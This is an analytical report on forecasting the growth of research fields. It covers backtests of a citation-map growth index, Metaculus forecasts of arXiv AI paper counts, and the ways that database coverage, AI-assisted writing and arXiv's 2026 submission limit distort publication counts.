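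A backtest for 2010 that uses the 2019 map relies on topic boundaries that nobody had in 2010. Suppose a few scattered papers from 2010 start a boom. Thousands of later papers cite them together, so they form their own community in the 2019 map, and the backtest treats that community as a small topic that already existed in 2010. In 2010 the same papers would have been spread over several older topics, and nobody could have forecast the growth of a community that was not yet on the map.

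Klavans and colleagues estimate that later citations would move fewer than 1% of papers to another community each year. They consider this problem not too severe, but they did not measure its effect on the index. Even a small movement could matter, because exceptional growth is rare and a handful of papers can determine whether a community of 25 shows it. The backtests also used Scopus as it stood years later, including backfilled records.

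The newer map scored higher than the older one in several fields. For forecasts made in 2014, its index was about 41% in computing, compared with 35% for the older map, and 22% in civics, compared with 13%. The improvement may be due to the better clustering algorithm used for the newer map, or to the four more years of citations after the forecast date that it included. The two effects cannot be separated using these results.

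For this reason, Klavans and colleagues trust forecasts more when they cover years after the map was built. Only the forecasts made in 2013 and 2014 on the older map qualify. They exceeded the 25% target, which is the best evidence that the method works.

The researchers set the four weights using the outcomes of those same two years, which weakens even this evidence. The advantage from this is probably small with 161,660 cases and only four weights, and fitting the model to other years gave broadly similar weights. The low scores for 2010 to 2012, which the researchers could not explain, are a more serious concern. An analyst with a newly built map would forecast from its last year of data. On the older map that year was 2012, and the index was below the target.

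A map that is never redrawn also cannot show new fields, since every new paper goes into an existing community. This matters less when researchers move between neighbouring topics, as when people who had worked on carbon nanotubes took up graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) after a practical way to make it was found in 2004.

### The lists for 2014 and 2018

Klavans and colleagues also published lists of named topics, which are easier to judge than an average. Their list for 2014 gives the ten highest-scoring communities in computing on the older map. Eight grew exceptionally by 2017, including the internet of things at 55% a year and software-defined networks at 46%. Of the other two, appliance load monitoring grew 4.4% a year and research on energy efficiency in mobile networks shrank by 1%. About 5% of all computing communities grew exceptionally, so ten random picks would most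 likely have included one success or none.

The top ten forecasts were not independent, though. Six were about mobile devices or communication networks, so a single boom in wireless technology could have made most of the ten correct. None was about deep learning, the most important development in computing of that decade, even though its boom was already under way. Deep learning communities may have ranked lower.

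A matching list from the newer map had six successes out of ten, despite the leak of future information. Its five largest communities all grew exceptionally, but only one of the five smallest did. Two of the failures had no clear theme, and the researchers suspect that the algorithm creates too many small communities when applied to past years.

By 2018 deep learning dominated the list, which this time covered only AI. The top ten topics were generative adversarial networks (a technique for producing realistic images), fault diagnosis in machines, convolutional neural networks, image segmentation, deep computational models, image captioning, hate speech detection, ReLU networks, few-shot learning and word embeddings. The forecasts ran to 2021. Klavans and colleagues said they looked forward to scoring them, but no score seems to have appeared.

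Most of the forecasts for the ten topics probably came true. Several of the topics belong to deep learning, and Boukhari and colleagues counted eleven times as many journal papers on deep neural networks in 2021 as in 2017. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, were a riskier choice, because large language models were about to replace them in many uses. But deep learning had already been booming for six years by 2018, so even if all ten forecasts came true, that would be little evidence that the method can spot a boom early.

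### The method in everyday use

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adopted the method for its own map of science. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, and sorted 104.9 million articles into 126,915 communities. They kept the weights that Klavans and colleagues had fitted to Scopus, but replaced the change in references with a measure of how recent a community's citations were.

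In backtests on three periods between 2014 and 2019, the index averaged 17%, well below the FUSE target. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute this to the merged data, which retains fewer of the citation links and so makes the communities less distinct. Using weights from another database, and applying one of them to a different indicator, may also have contributed.

For AI communities the average was 19%, but it ranged from 8% to 43%. The clustering algorithm starts from random numbers, and the researchers ran it nine times for each period. They found most of the variation came from changes in which papers were grouped together in the AI communities. The method could therefore look useless or excellent depending on where the algorithm happened to draw the boundaries. The original study's figure of 44% for vision and language processing calls for the same caution because it came from a single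 map.

Rahkovsky and colleagues forecast that 161 of 600 AI communities would grow exceptionally between May 2020 and May 2023. Generative adversarial networks and hate speech detection again ranked near the top. Topics score higher if they have recent papers and a current peak, so this suggests that both were still growing two years after the 2018 list.

CSET later found that 50,076 communities across all subjects had grown at least 8% a year over the previous three years, but it forecast exceptional growth over the next three years for only 4,187. Assuming that every fast-growing community would keep growing fast would have produced a list about twelve times as long.

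The forecasts did much worse in use than in the backtests. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that only about 10% of the communities the model flagged went on to grow exceptionally. This percentage is the model's precision, which the index cannot exceed, so the index was at most about 10%. The backtests' index of 17% would correspond to a precision of roughly a quarter.

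Even the 10% figure may overstate the model's skill, because just under 9% of communities in ETO's more recent data had exceptional growth. If the proportion was similar among the communities that the older model judged, picking communities at random would have worked almost as well. ETO does not explain the drop. The pandemic disrupted publishing during some of these years, but leaked information in the backtests would also produce a drop, since it would improve the backtest results without improving real forecasts.

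### Later attempts to improve the forecasts

Boyack and Klavans (2022), two of the original researchers, raised the index from 32.2% to 39.6% for 20,747 communities in Scopus in *An improved practical approach to forecasting exceptional growth in research*. They smoothed the indicators over several years to reduce the effect of any one unusual year, and chose the two best indicators separately for each of 26 fields. If they still made 1.5 times as many forecasts as there were successes, precision rose from about 41% to 47% and recall from about 61% to 71%.

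Some of that gain may not last. The 123 indicators form 7,503 possible pairs for each field, but an average field had only about 800 communities, few of which would have grown exceptionally. With so many pairs to try, some will fit the past well by luck. The data that Boyack and Klavans (2022) released as *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* cover forecasts from a single year, 2016. The gain would be more credible if the same pairs also performed best in other years.

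Ofer and colleagues, who made five-year forecasts for 125 PubMed topics, found that topics with many review articles relative to original research tended to lose share later, perhaps because people write reviews once a field has matured. Klavans and colleagues had tested the number of reviews and found that it added almost nothing, but they did not test the ratio.

The other signal is patents. For CRISPR, Ofer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between papers and the previous year's patents, compared with 0.93 for patents from the same year. They read this as a sign that patents lead papers, but the evidence is weak because any two series that rise steeply together will correlate strongly, whichever comes first. Across all 125 topics, the correlation was only slightly higher with patents from five years earlier (0.40) than with patents from the same year (0.37).

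Ofer and colleagues also made forecasts for 2022 using data up to 2017. Their model correctly predicted that graph neural networks and cumin would gain share, and that MRI and antibiotics would reverse their recent direction. It also predicted that influenza would decline, which turned out to be wrong, probably because of COVID-19. They report that most predictions got the direction right, but they list only some of them, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. They also picked the 125 topics by hand, which introduces a selection problem that a map of all research avoids.

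*The Statistical Validation of Innovation Lens* (2025) compared an algorithm for predicting research with hypothetical researchers who follow trends. The only citation counts available were from August 2025, so the trend-followers probably benefited from knowing which papers would later become influential. The algorithm still did better, which makes the result more convincing than the usual comparison, where leaked information tends to favour the forecaster. However, citation data existed for only a fraction of the articles.

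ETO has since replaced its four-indicator model with a neural network that uses 141 features, including past publication counts, the proportion of preprints and the number of collaborations between countries. It trained the network on forecasts from 2015 to 2022 and reports large gains over the old approach. ETO held back a fifth of the communities for testing, but it did not hold back any years. The network could therefore learn from the training communities how the pandemic or the boom in language models had affected growth, which a real forecaster would not have known in advance.

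The old leak also remains. According to ETO's *Documentation*, CSET last redrew its communities in 2025, after every year in the training data, and papers can still change community as they collect citations. The first forecasts free of both problems use data up to the end of 2025 and cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can score them fully before 2029.

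## Public forecasting questions on arXiv paper counts

Public forecasting questions mostly avoid the leaks that weaken backtests, because people make their forecasts before the final result exists. In December 2020, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, opened a series of questions on how many papers about particular AI topics would appear on arXiv. The questions were part of a prize tournament that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned. By June 2023, 17 of the paper-count questions had resolved, and the forecasts were too high on nearly all of them.

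### How the questions worked

Each question fixed an arXiv search, a start date and an end date. For example, Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020) covered the six months from 14 December 2020. (An e-print is a paper posted online, and explainability research tries to give people understandable reasons for a model's output.)

Forecasters entered a probability for every possible count, and the site combined their answers. The combined forecast had a median of 287 papers, with the middle 50% of the probability between 239 and 338. The search eventually returned 260 papers.

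Specifying the search in advance prevents arguments about which papers belong to the field, but the question's label can still mislead. In *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an essay for a Metaculus contest, BellardiaLemonus found only 67 arXiv papers since 2000 containing the exact phrase "AI safety", while the question's own search gave 1,557 papers up to the end of 2021. Unless the two searches looked at different parts of each paper, the "safety" forecasts were almost entirely about interpretability and explainability.

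The six-month questions also stayed open for the first two months of the period, so forecasters could run the search and count the papers from a third of the period before making a final forecast. If they did this for the safety question, their error of 27 papers came entirely from the last four months, which they overestimated by about 16%. The one-year and two-year questions also closed two months into their periods, when a much smaller share of the total was known.

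### Forecasts and results

The table gives the final median forecast, the result and the percentage error for all 17 questions. Few-shot learning means learning a task from a few examples, and multimodal learning combines different kinds of data, such as text and images.

| Topic | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | 749 / 744 (+1%) | 1,787 / 1,671 (+7%) | 4,405 / 4,089 (+8%) |
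| AI safety, interpretability or explainability | 287 / 260 (+10%) | 583 / 560 (+4%) | 1,464 / 1,211 (+21%) |
| Multimodal learning | 106 / 109 (−3%) | 256 / 248 (+3%) | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,748 / 1,590 (+10%) | 4,031 / 3,375 (+19%) | 8,769* / 7,202 (+22%) |
| Language processing | 4,391 / 3,938 (+12%) | 9,585 / 8,066 (+19%) | 21,083* / 17,199 (+23%) |
| Computer vision | 8,713* / 8,207 (+6%) | 19,667* / 17,249 (+14%) | 44,676* / 37,123 (+20%) |

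The asterisks mark forecasts from the site's own formula for combining users' answers. The others are ordinary community medians.

All six medians for few-shot learning and AI safety were too high. The Metaculus (2020) forecast for multimodal learning was the only median in the table that was too low, and it missed by three papers. The average overestimate grew from 6% over six months to 11% over one year and 19% over two.

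*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 tournament questions that had resolved by then. On the one-year question about language processing, Prieto wrote that forecasters had bet on continued exponential growth, but that actual growth was surprisingly weak compared with previous years.

Subtracting the one-year figures from the two-year ones gives a rough estimate of the growth that forecasters expected in the second year. It is rough because the two periods began a month apart and medians don't subtract exactly. For AI safety, forecasters expected about 50% more papers in the second year than in the first, but growth slowed and the increase was about 16%. Few-shot learning kept growing quickly, with an increase of 45% against the 47% they expected.

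A forecast of no growth would have been more accurate than the forecasters' predictions for four of the five topics. Doubling the one-year counts gives two-year totals that are 6 to 8% too low for those four. For few-shot learning, the doubled count is 18% too low, and the forecasters did better. The comparison is unfair to the forecasters because it uses full counts for 2021, and they had seen only the first few months of that year.

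Prieto found that the forecasters overestimated the number of papers and the growth of computing power but underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. He also suspected that paper counts over periods as short as six months depend more on when conferences take place than on a field's underlying growth.

### Were paper counts easier to forecast?

An earlier review of the site's AI questions, from July 2021, suggested that paper counts were unusually easy to forecast. It covered 16 resolved questions with numerical answers and used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Only two results fell inside the forecast's middle 50% range, and both questions asked for paper counts. The reviewer thought extending the trend was probably enough to come close to a good forecast on such questions.

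If the ranges had been the right width, about eight of the 16 results should have fallen inside them. If the questions were independent, two or fewer results would fall inside by chance about once in 500 times, so the forecasters were very likely overconfident. The evidence that paper counts were easier to forecast is much weaker. Ranges of the right width would contain both paper-count results a quarter of the time, and the reviewer noticed what the two questions had in common only after seeing the results.

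Results from the larger tournament don't support the idea. In the data behind Prieto's analysis, which uses the site's own formula throughout, 8 of the 17 paper counts (47%) fell inside the middle 50% range, compared with 23 of the 52 other results (44%).

The forecast ranges were too high, even though that 47% looks like good calibration. All nine results outside the ranges fell below them, whereas a calibrated forecaster would expect about four below and four above. Six results fell in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, where fewer than two should have been. All six were one-year or two-year counts for reinforcement learning, language processing or computer vision.

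The seventeen questions are also much weaker evidence than they appear to be. They cover the same database in the same two years, and most of each one-year period lies inside the corresponding two-year period. A general slowdown in AI papers during 2021 could therefore have made nearly all the forecasts too high at once. The results show that this crowd overestimated AI's paper output in 2021 and 2022, but they don't show that crowds usually overestimate paper output.

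Other aggregate forecasts were more accurate, but their forecasters also had more information. In 2019 the community's median forecast for the number of AI papers on arXiv that year was 27,400, and the result was 27,050. Metaculus (2019) kept that question open until the end of October, when most of the year's papers had already appeared. On a question by the user Tamay (2019) about the percentage of those papers that would be about language processing, the forecast was 16% and the result was 15.21%, but forecasting stayed open until the last day of the year.

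CSET asked a similar question on a forecasting platform that RAND later took over. The count covered papers with any of five arXiv labels, including machine learning and robotics, and used the original submission date for revised papers (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020). The result for July to September 2020 was 10,808 papers. The crowd's mean forecast was 10,793, which was 15 too low (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021).

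Forecasters disagreed a good deal despite that near-perfect mean. Forecasting stayed open until the period ended, yet the crowd's final forecast gave only a 56% chance to the correct range of 10,000 to 12,000 papers, and a 25% chance to more than 12,000. Errors in opposite directions seem to have cancelled out in the mean, and many forecasters had probably not updated their answers as the papers came in.

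### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The tournament also included questions covering six to ten years. The table gives the latest available median for each, all from late 2024 or 2025.

| Topic | Period | Median | Middle 50% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, interpretability or explainability | 2021 through 2026 | 7,121 | 4,841 to 10,060 |
| AI safety, interpretability or explainability | February 2021 to February 2031 | about 14,500 | about 8,400 to 23,400 |
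| Few-shot learning | 2020 through 2026 | above 20,000 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | January 2021 through 2026 | 35,600 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | December 2020 through 2030 | above 50,000 | 38,500 to above 50,000 |
| Language processing | January 2021 to January 2030 | 110,000 | 85,800 to 147,000 |
| Multimodal learning | February 2021 to February 2031 | 8,270 | 5,020 to 14,600 |

People could update these forecasts for about four years, so they are not forecasts from 2020 or 2021. Metaculus closed the safety question, which covers 2021 through 2026, in February 2025, when more than two thirds of that period was over. Even then, the top of the middle 50% range was twice the bottom.

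After the one-year questions resolved in January 2022, BellardiaLemonus reported a median of 13,000 papers for the few-shot question. The median had risen to 19,200 on Metaculus by autumn 2024, and it finished above 20,000, the highest value the question allowed. The crowd had slightly overestimated few-shot papers over one and two years, but its early seven-year median was probably too low. Few-shot papers were appearing at about 2,400 a year by 2022, and at that rate the total would have passed 13,000 before the end of 2026.

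The safety median moved much less, from 6,600 in BellardiaLemonus's essay to 7,121 at closing. The question is due to resolve on 31 December 2026, but nobody seems to have published a current count using the same search. The earlier results included about 650 safety papers in the year to February 2023. For the total to reach 7,121, the yearly count would have to grow by a little over a third a year after that. The bottom of the middle 50% range requires growth of about 15% a year, and the top nearly 60%. If growth had stayed at the 16% seen in the second year, the total would be about 5,000.

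The median forecasts for 2026 and February 2031 are hard to reconcile. Steady growth towards 7,121 papers would mean about 2,200 in 2026 alone, but a total of 14,500 by February 2031 would leave only about 1,800 a year after that. Anyone who accepted both medians would have to expect the annual number of papers to fall after 2026. However, Metaculus had 79 forecasters on the 2026 question and 51 on the 2031 question, and medians from different groups need not be consistent.

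BellardiaLemonus suggested that about 98,000 language processing papers by January 2030 might be closer than the crowd's median forecast of 110,000, because the crowd had overestimated the one-year count. A total of 98,000 requires growth of only about 6% a year from the 2022 level, and 110,000 requires 9 or 10%. But arXiv's total intake and the number of papers accepted at ACL have both recently grown much faster than that. Even 110,000 now looks too low, so lowering the forecast probably made it worse.

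## What distorts publication counts, and by how much

arXiv's monthly intake doubled in two years, but the number of researchers can hardly have doubled too. A count can rise because people do more research, or because a database, a search definition or a publishing habit turns the same research into more counted papers.

A constant error distorts a forecast much less than a changing one. If a database contains half of a field's papers every year, its count is too low but grows at the right rate. If that share instead grows by 5% a year while the field grows by 10%, the count grows by 15.5% a year (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). After ten years, the field has grown to 2.6 times its original size and the count to 4.2 times its original value.

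Growth in the publication count can also slow because coverage stops rising. Suppose a field grows by 10% a year, while coverage starts at 50% and grows by 5% a year. The count grows by 15.5% a year until coverage reaches 100%, after about 14 years. Its growth then drops to 10%, which an analyst could mistake for the first sign of a ceiling.

An error in a publication count leaves the measured growth unchanged only if it changes the count by the same percentage every year. If a search returns 200 false matches every year while the number of real papers rises from 100 to 400, the count rises from 300 to 600, so it doubles when it should quadruple. Errors also multiply, so three that each add 3% a year together add 9.3% a year.

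### Backfill and indexing delay

Klavans and colleagues recorded how many Scopus papers from each year they had when they built their older map in late 2013, and how many they added at each later update.

| Year of publication | Papers in late 2013 | Papers in May 2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 926,967 | 953,461 | 2.9% |
| 2004 | 1,343,284 | 1,395,138 | 3.9% |
| 2008 | 1,802,622 | 1,899,736 | 5.4% |
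| 2011 | 2,159,551 | 2,314,498 | 7.2% |
| 2012 | 2,169,761 | 2,416,960 | 11.4% |

The counts for recent years rose the most, so the early data made growth seem to stop. A uniform rise of 11% would not have changed the growth rate. In late 2013 the count for 2012 was only 0.5% above the count for 2011, but by May 2018 the difference was 4.4%. The distortion is smaller in long-term averages, with growth from 2002 to 2012 at 6.7% a year in the early data and 7.2% in the later data.

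Indexing delay, the time a database takes to add a new paper, has the same effect, but the effect is larger and doesn't last as long. In January 2016 the map had 1,688,949 papers from 2015, 69% of the number from that year it had by May 2018. An analyst who compared 2015 with 2014 that January would have seen a 29% fall in papers.

The best correction is to compare counts taken the same length of time after each year ended. In May 2018, the count for 2017 was 5.2% below the count for 2016, but 1.0% above what the 2016 count had been in May 2017. In the researchers' newer map, built from 2019 data, the growth was 2.7%, so the correction got the direction right and removed most of the error. This method requires saved copies of old counts. Analysts who have none can leave out the latest year or two, but they will then notice real changes later.

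### Databases with different coverage

In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) merged three databases and found 1.73 million English-language AI articles from 2010 to 2019. Microsoft Academic Graph contained 90% of them, Dimensions 65% and Web of Science 48%.

A database that missed half of a field's articles would not distort the field's growth rate if the proportion missed stayed the same. But if its coverage of AI rose from 48% to 65% over ten years, that alone would add about 3% a year to the count. In Murdick and colleagues' comparison, the dates when China overtook the United States and the European Union in highly cited AI articles varied by one to three years depending on the database.

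Combining databases fills many of the gaps. Web of Science and Dimensions together supplied 171,000 AI articles that Microsoft's database lacked. But the available sources change. Microsoft's database closed in 2021, and CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes a merged collection of more than 260 million publications from six databases. When the sources change, an analyst has to recount every past year from the new ones, because joining the new series to the old one would create a false jump.

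### Four ways to find AI papers

The search definition can matter as much as the database. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) applied four methods for identifying AI papers to the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. They also checked how many papers from 13 leading AI conferences each method found.

| Method | How it identifies AI papers | AI papers found | Conference papers found |
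|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in titles and abstracts | 2.49 million | 50% |
| Fields of study | Similarity between a paper's text and descriptions of each subject | 2.72 million | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | A language model trained on arXiv's subject labels | 2.71 million | 81% |
| Research clusters | Every paper in a citation cluster that is mostly about AI | 1.73 million | 76% |

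Three of the totals are close, but the methods found largely different papers. Together, the four methods selected about five million papers, of which only 595,000 (12%) were selected by all four. The classifier selected just 55% of the papers found by keyword. The share of papers with a Chinese institution ranged from 35% to 44%, depending on the method.

The classifier's advantage on conference papers is partly unfair, because its training data included many of them. Some of its misses were also reasonable, such as a web conference paper on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace.

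Keywords are especially risky for measuring growth because vocabulary changes. CSET compiled its list in 2019 and 2020, so the terms probably fit recent papers better than older ones. Murdick and colleagues compared an earlier version of the classifier with two other methods, one based on keywords and the other partly based on them. On a score combining precision and recall, the classifier outperformed them by 88% for papers from 2010 to 2014 but by only 47% for papers from 2015 to 2019.

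If the classifier was equally accurate in both periods, the other methods' score improved by about 28% (1.88/1.47). If they improved by finding a larger proportion of AI papers, their counts would have grown roughly 5% a year faster than AI research did. This estimate is rough because better precision could explain some of the improvement.

How a field is defined can also change a forecast. The Allen Institute for AI projected that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI papers in 2025. CSET found that China had already done so in 2018. Only 29% of the papers met both groups' definitions of AI, though the groups also differed in how they assigned papers to countries and handled citation ties.

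The most reliable approach is to apply one version of a classifier to every year, then have people read a sample of papers from each year to check whether the classifier misses more in some years than in others. Calculating the growth rate with two or three methods also shows how much the rate depends on how the field is defined. Neither step settles what belongs in a field, and researchers dispute this for AI safety in particular.

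### Fashionable labels

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers every year, and the share of authors who use a fashionable new name for it rises from 20% to 60% in four years. A search for that name will show the field growing by 32% a year, even though it has not grown. When authors move on to another name, the same search will show a collapse. Such renaming explains part of the nearly ninetyfold rise in the use of the label "large language models" at ACL.

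Authors also choose their papers' arXiv categories. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while total arXiv submissions doubled. Some of the AI category's growth may come from people filing applied work there that they would once have filed elsewhere.

Searching for a field's old and new names together removes much of the error from simple renaming. Grouping papers by citation also helps, because it doesn't depend on vocabulary. Authors who stretch a label to cover work at the edge of a field are harder to correct for, because they often cite the field's famous papers, which can put their work in the same citation group.

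### Bonuses, split papers and paper mills

Some universities pay or promote researchers according to how many papers they publish, which encourages them to publish small results and split large ones across several papers. Introducing or abolishing such a reward changes the growth rate of publication counts for several years, but a reward that has stayed the same for decades has little effect on it.

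Researchers rarely measure this effect separately, but Tijssen and colleagues found that papers per researcher rose by an average of 2.4% a year. Bonuses and splitting together added no more than that on average, unless researchers were otherwise becoming less productive. Real gains in productivity and wider database coverage probably explain some of the rise, and the effect may have been much larger in individual countries.

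Splitting studies into several papers adds to growth in the publication count only while the practice is becoming more common. If the average study produced one paper at the start of a decade and one and a half at the end, the count would grow 4.1% a year even if the number of studies stayed the same. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, reports that arXiv is receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", its term for several articles split from one study.

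Duplicated research raises counts in much the same way. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 3,465 papers on selected links between exposures and health outcomes in a large American health survey. The study found that 411 of the papers (12%) were effectively redundant. If that share had risen from zero over three years, it would have added about 4% a year to the count.

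Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell places on the author list. NCSES's filter for doubtful peer review removes 5 to 9% of articles a year. That share is a rough guide to the scale of the fraud, though the filter also removes honest papers and misses fraud in reputable journals.

Even if doubtful papers had risen steadily from 5% to 9% of the total over ten years, they would have added only about 0.4% a year to the growth of world output. The effect could be larger in a single field. NCSES removed 21% of articles in materials science. If the share of doubtful papers in that field had risen from zero to 21% over ten years, it would have added 2.4% a year to the field's growth.

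Analysts can use the same filter to remove retracted papers from every year's count. But journals often take years to retract a paper, so the filter misses more of the recent papers that will eventually be retracted. This makes growth look too fast, the opposite of the error from backfill.

### AI-assisted writing

AI-assisted writing is now the most important distortion to measure, because it has spread to most fields within a few years. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science) between January 2018 and June 2024. It excludes core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research does not inflate the results.

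The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, and used the differences in vocabulary to detect AI-assisted abstracts. They counted authors as AI users from the month of their first flagged paper, and compared their output before and after that month with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

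The increase was larger for people who probably found writing in English harder. On arXiv it was 43% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) also found a bigger rise in AI-generated text outside English-speaking countries. AI writing may therefore distort comparisons between countries as well as estimates of total growth.

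Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method would find an increase even if AI had no effect. By definition, an author has no flagged papers in the month before their first one, so that month tends to have few papers. Later months can include flagged papers, so they look productive by comparison.

If a detector flags a random fraction p of papers and authors' output varies only by chance, their output in the month before their first flagged paper averages 1 − p times its normal level. Output then appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is a false increase of 43% when p = 0.3.

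Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis and found an increase of about 43%. When they replaced the detector with meaningless rules, flagging papers at random gave an average increase of about 35%, and flagging abstracts containing the words "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%. The original result is therefore not good evidence that AI raised output, though an effect may still exist.

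In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it is too small to explain their whole result. Their detector flagged about 15% of papers at the looser of two thresholds, which would produce a false increase of only about 17%. The increase they found with the real detector was still about 13% larger than the one they found by flagging papers at random at the same rate.

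They also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17%, or 25% with a stricter threshold, while the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. The 2022 to 2024 comparison has no control group, so the increase includes the effect of anything else that raised output in those two years. A comparison whose control group included future adopters showed an increase of about 7%, which Kusumegi and colleagues consider a minimum.

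An increase of 7 to 25% for authors who used AI up to mid-2024 seems more believable than the original 36%. AI may not have caused even this increase, because people who were about to write more papers may have been more likely to try it. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of social and behavioural scientists that associated AI use with 15% more output in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. That study also identified AI users from their text, so it has some of the same weaknesses. If it is right, though, the effect more than doubled in a year, and that growth would distort the trend in publication counts.

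These estimates are far too small to explain arXiv's growth since September 2024. If half of all authors took up AI over two years and each wrote 20% more, the count would rise by 10%. Boboris's figures imply that arXiv's monthly submissions grew 9.6% a year from September 2016 to September 2024. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, but it received 40,363, or 63% more. Either the newer AI tools have a much larger effect than those available up to mid-2024, or many more people are submitting papers.

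Both seem to be happening in mathematics. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), arXiv's mathematics submissions rose 33.6% in 2026, and single-author submissions rose 54.7%, from 8,450 to 13,070. Single-author papers accounted for about half of the overall increase. The number of highly productive authors with no matched arXiv activity in the two preceding periods rose from 90 to 267.

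Whether such growth is a distortion depends on what the analyst wants to measure. If AI helps a mathematician prove twice as many theorems, the additional papers reflect additional research, so the count overstates only the growth in the number of mathematicians. If AI helps the mathematician publish results that were once too minor, the count overstates the growth of research as well.

There is evidence that many AI-written papers are weak. Wang and colleagues describe a fully automated system that produced 166 complete papers on 67 AI topics. Reviews of 140 of them averaged 3.17 on the scale used by ICLR, a leading AI conference, and only 11% of these papers averaged six or more. But a researcher who uses AI for drafting may do much better than a fully automated system.

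### arXiv's limit on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, according to Avasthi. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, so the rules may change again.

The limit followed several other restrictions. Gault reports that arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author in January 2026, and in May announced one-year bans for AI-generated "slop". The Decoder notes that review and position papers had never officially qualified, but moderators had often let them through. Counts of computer science papers from before and after the late 2025 change therefore cover different kinds of paper.

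arXiv received 42,152 submissions in the first month of the limit, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education. One month is not enough to show that the limit failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

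If arXiv enforced the limit without exceptions, those 42,152 submissions came from at least 21,076 people. As more people reach the limit, the count depends more on the number of submitters and less on how much each one writes. Authors may also delay papers, post them elsewhere or combine small results into longer papers.

Extrapolation assumes that whatever caused past growth will continue, and AI-assisted writing and the limit both violate that assumption. arXiv's intake grew 9.6% a year for eight years and then 40% a year for two. The average over the decade is 15% a year, which matches neither period. A forecast for September 2028 therefore depends heavily on which period it extrapolates from.

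| Growth rate taken from | Growth per year | Forecast for September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to September 2024 | 9.6% | about 48,500 |
| September 2016 to September 2026 | 15% | about 53,500 |
| September 2024 to September 2026 | 40% | about 79,200 |

All three rates predate the limit. An analyst should treat October 2026 as the start of a new series and wait for at least a year of data before estimating its growth. Until then, a slowdown could mean that researchers are losing interest in a topic or that its most prolific authors have used up their two submissions.

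### Research that never enters the count

Publication counts also leave out work that authors never submit to a journal, conference or preprint server. Companies keep some research secret and release other work only in reports or blog posts. If the unpublished share of a field's research rose from 20% to 50% in five years, a field growing 20% a year would appear to grow 9% a year. Analysts usually have to estimate the amount of secret research from staff numbers or spending.

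The distortion from language is easier to measure. In the collection that Schoeberl and colleagues used, 15% of publications appeared only in a language other than English, compared with about 1% on arXiv. In a database that covers mostly English, a country's research will appear to be expanding if its researchers switch to English-language journals. Schoeberl and colleagues' arXiv classifier works only on English text, so they recommend using keywords for Chinese papers, but changes in vocabulary can then distort the counts again.

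An analyst can count reports and blog posts by keeping a fixed list of organisations and checking every year's output in the same way. But the list will omit new organisations, and adding them will raise recent counts unless the analyst also searches their earlier work. Blog posts also vary so much in length and quality that counting each one as equal to a paper makes little sense.

### Which corrections work

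Every correction depends on something staying constant.

| Correction | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publication share | Changes that affect all subjects equally | Renaming, and changes that affect some subjects more than others |
| Fixed venues | Journals added to the database | Growth of the venues and movement to new ones |
| Full-time-equivalent authors | Splitting and higher output per author | New authors of weak papers, and authorship for sale |
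| Several databases | Gaps in a single database | Unpublished work, and changes in the sources |

Publication share is the most useful single correction because it is easy to calculate and corrects for several distortions at once. Suppose the world's literature grows 5% a year, a field's literature grows 10%, and the database's coverage of every field grows 5%. The field's count in the database grows 15.5% and the database's total grows 10.25%, so the field's share grows 4.8%, as it would with constant coverage.

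But if the added papers are all from other subjects, the field's count grows only 10% and its share falls by 0.2% a year. A field growing twice as fast as science would appear not to be growing. AI-assisted writing is also uneven across subjects. Combinatorics papers on arXiv rose by 57% in the year when all mathematics papers there rose by 34%, so their share of mathematics rose by 18%. The share cannot show whether combinatorics attracted more mathematicians or suits AI tools better.

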